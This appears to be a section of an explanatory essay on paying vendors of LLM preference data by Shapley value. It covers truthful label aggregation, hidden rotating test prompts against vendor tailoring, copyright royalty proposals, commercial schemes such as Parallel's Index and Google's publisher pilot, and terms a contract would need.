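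$$w_{\text{new}}=w\,\big(1-\alpha\,\overline{(q-a)^2}\big),$$

where the bar denotes an average over the round's prompts and $\alpha$ sets how harshly errors count. A labeller who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from saying so, and 0.30 from claiming certainty. With $\alpha=0.5$, ten rounds of honesty leave an expected weight of about 0.33, compared with 0.20 for ten rounds of false certainty. An ordinary average has no such penalty, so a labeller can pull the result towards their own opinion by always giving extreme ratings.

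In Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, the labellers are mobile users who judge, for example, whether a road is congested. Road sensors later provide the right answer. The paper proves that honesty remains optimal and that the system's average error approaches that of the best labeller, even when only one labeller responds in each round.

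This works well for questions whose answers somebody can check, but no sensor can determine which of two poems is better. For preference data, the closest substitute would be to have trusted labellers rejudge a random sample of each vendor's prompts and to base part of the payment on agreement with them. That would catch the vendor who turned 70% into 90%, but would also penalise a vendor whose labellers honestly disagree with the trusted ones.

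### Data written to fit the test

A vendor can also raise its dataset's value without falsifying labels. Suppose A's vendor learns a fifth of the test prompts and adds excellent responses to them. If A gains 20 points on those prompts and 6 on the rest, its measured value is 8.8 points, but the extra 2.8 points bring almost no benefit to users.

Some tailoring to the test is desirable. A vendor that knows the test is 30% safety prompts may collect more safety data, which is presumably what the developer wants. The developer can therefore publish the kinds of prompts and their weights in the contract, but keep the prompts themselves hidden. It can also draw new prompts for each payment period and publish the old ones afterwards. A large gap between a source's value on old and new prompts would be a warning sign that the vendor is tailoring its data to particular prompts.

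Hidden prompts make it harder for vendors to check their pay. A vendor with a low value can't tell whether its data was poor or the prompts were unusual, and a developer could choose prompts that favour one supplier. The hash described earlier only prevents the developer from changing the prompts later. Xu and colleagues use a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which one short code commits its owner to a whole collection. With such a code, the developer could reveal a few prompts for inspection and keep the rest secret. Xu and colleagues note that these records show that nobody has altered the data, but not that the valuation was correct. By extension, the records wouldn't show that the prompts were fair to begin with. An independent body that chooses and holds the prompts would help more.

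Rotation also makes pay less predictable. With the earlier standard error of 0.022 for 512 prompts, a source's value typically changes by about 0.03 from one draw to the next. For a source worth 0.05, that could be more than half its income. Averaging over several periods would reduce these changes. Rotation doesn't stop a vendor from writing in a style that the reward model overrates on every prompt, so the developer may have to keep the choice of scorer secret too, or use several.

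### Proposals and commercial schemes

Most proposals for Shapley payments concern copyright. Wang and colleagues define a coalition's utility as the log-probability that its model would produce the content the user received, relative to a model trained only on public-domain data. An owner therefore earns a high royalty for a picture if their work made it more likely. They suggest calculating shares for a sample of transactions and applying the average to all revenue. They assume owners are honest and expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners.

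*Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) argues against a single upfront payment because nobody knows at training time which data will be in demand. In the extreme case, 1% of the data might account for everything users generate. In *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, Zhang proposes continuing payments in proportion to influence, so a provider with 20% influence on an answer that earns $10 would get $2. The proposal would extend the influence estimates to RLHF, which would bring in preference data.

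The clearest commercial use of the Shapley value is to pay for sources that AI agents consult while they work. Parallel (2026), a company that sells web access to AI agents, launched a platform called Index in May 2026. Index estimates each source's Shapley value for a task and pays more for content that is hard to replace or that helps with valuable work. Fortune (2026), a launch partner, reports that the others include The Atlantic and PitchBook, and that the system will at first cover only agents that use Parallel's tools. Index values what an agent reads, so it doesn't need to align a model for every coalition.

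Google is testing a similar scheme, though it doesn't mention the Shapley value. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that the pilot pays publishers whose content contributes significantly to AI answers. Publishers see a monthly amount but not how Google calculated it. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports roughly 100 participants. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that small and midsize sites get less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue from the pilot, while one early participant earns more than a million dollars a year.

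In Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, a Microsoft executive warns that pricing every use individually makes buyers' costs unpredictable.

No public scheme appears to pay contributors of preference data by Shapley value. Tamine and colleagues mention fair prices and rewards as possible uses of their method but don't propose a payment rule. The usual arrangements are much simpler. Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes how Scale and Mercor pay contractors to grade model outputs, while Arena gets about 5 million people a month to do it for free and sells the resulting rankings and analytics to AI labs. The data company codatta proposes royalties for expert annotators, which would at least let their pay depend on later use.

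### Terms for a contract

A developer who wanted to pay A, B and C by Shapley value would need the vendors' agreement on at least these terms:

- which legal entities count as one contributor, and what happens to copied, split or derived data;
- which model the payments concern, and how the developer trains the models for smaller coalitions;
- the scorer, the kinds of prompts and their weights, who holds the hidden prompts, and when the vendors may see them;
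- the value rule, the method of estimating it, and the margin within which two vendors count as tied;
- whether the money is a fixed sum, a price per point or a share of revenue, and how much the developer or the maker of the base model keeps;
- any guaranteed minimum, and the evidence of costs that a vendor must supply for it;
- whether a negative value leads to a charge, a zero payment or exclusion, and whether the floor applies to each prompt, each test or the total;
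- how the developer checks labels for honesty, and what a vendor loses if they fail the check;
- when the developer recalculates the values, since a new vendor with similar data can lower A's share without any change in A;
- who may inspect the single-source models and raw scores, and who settles a dispute about them.
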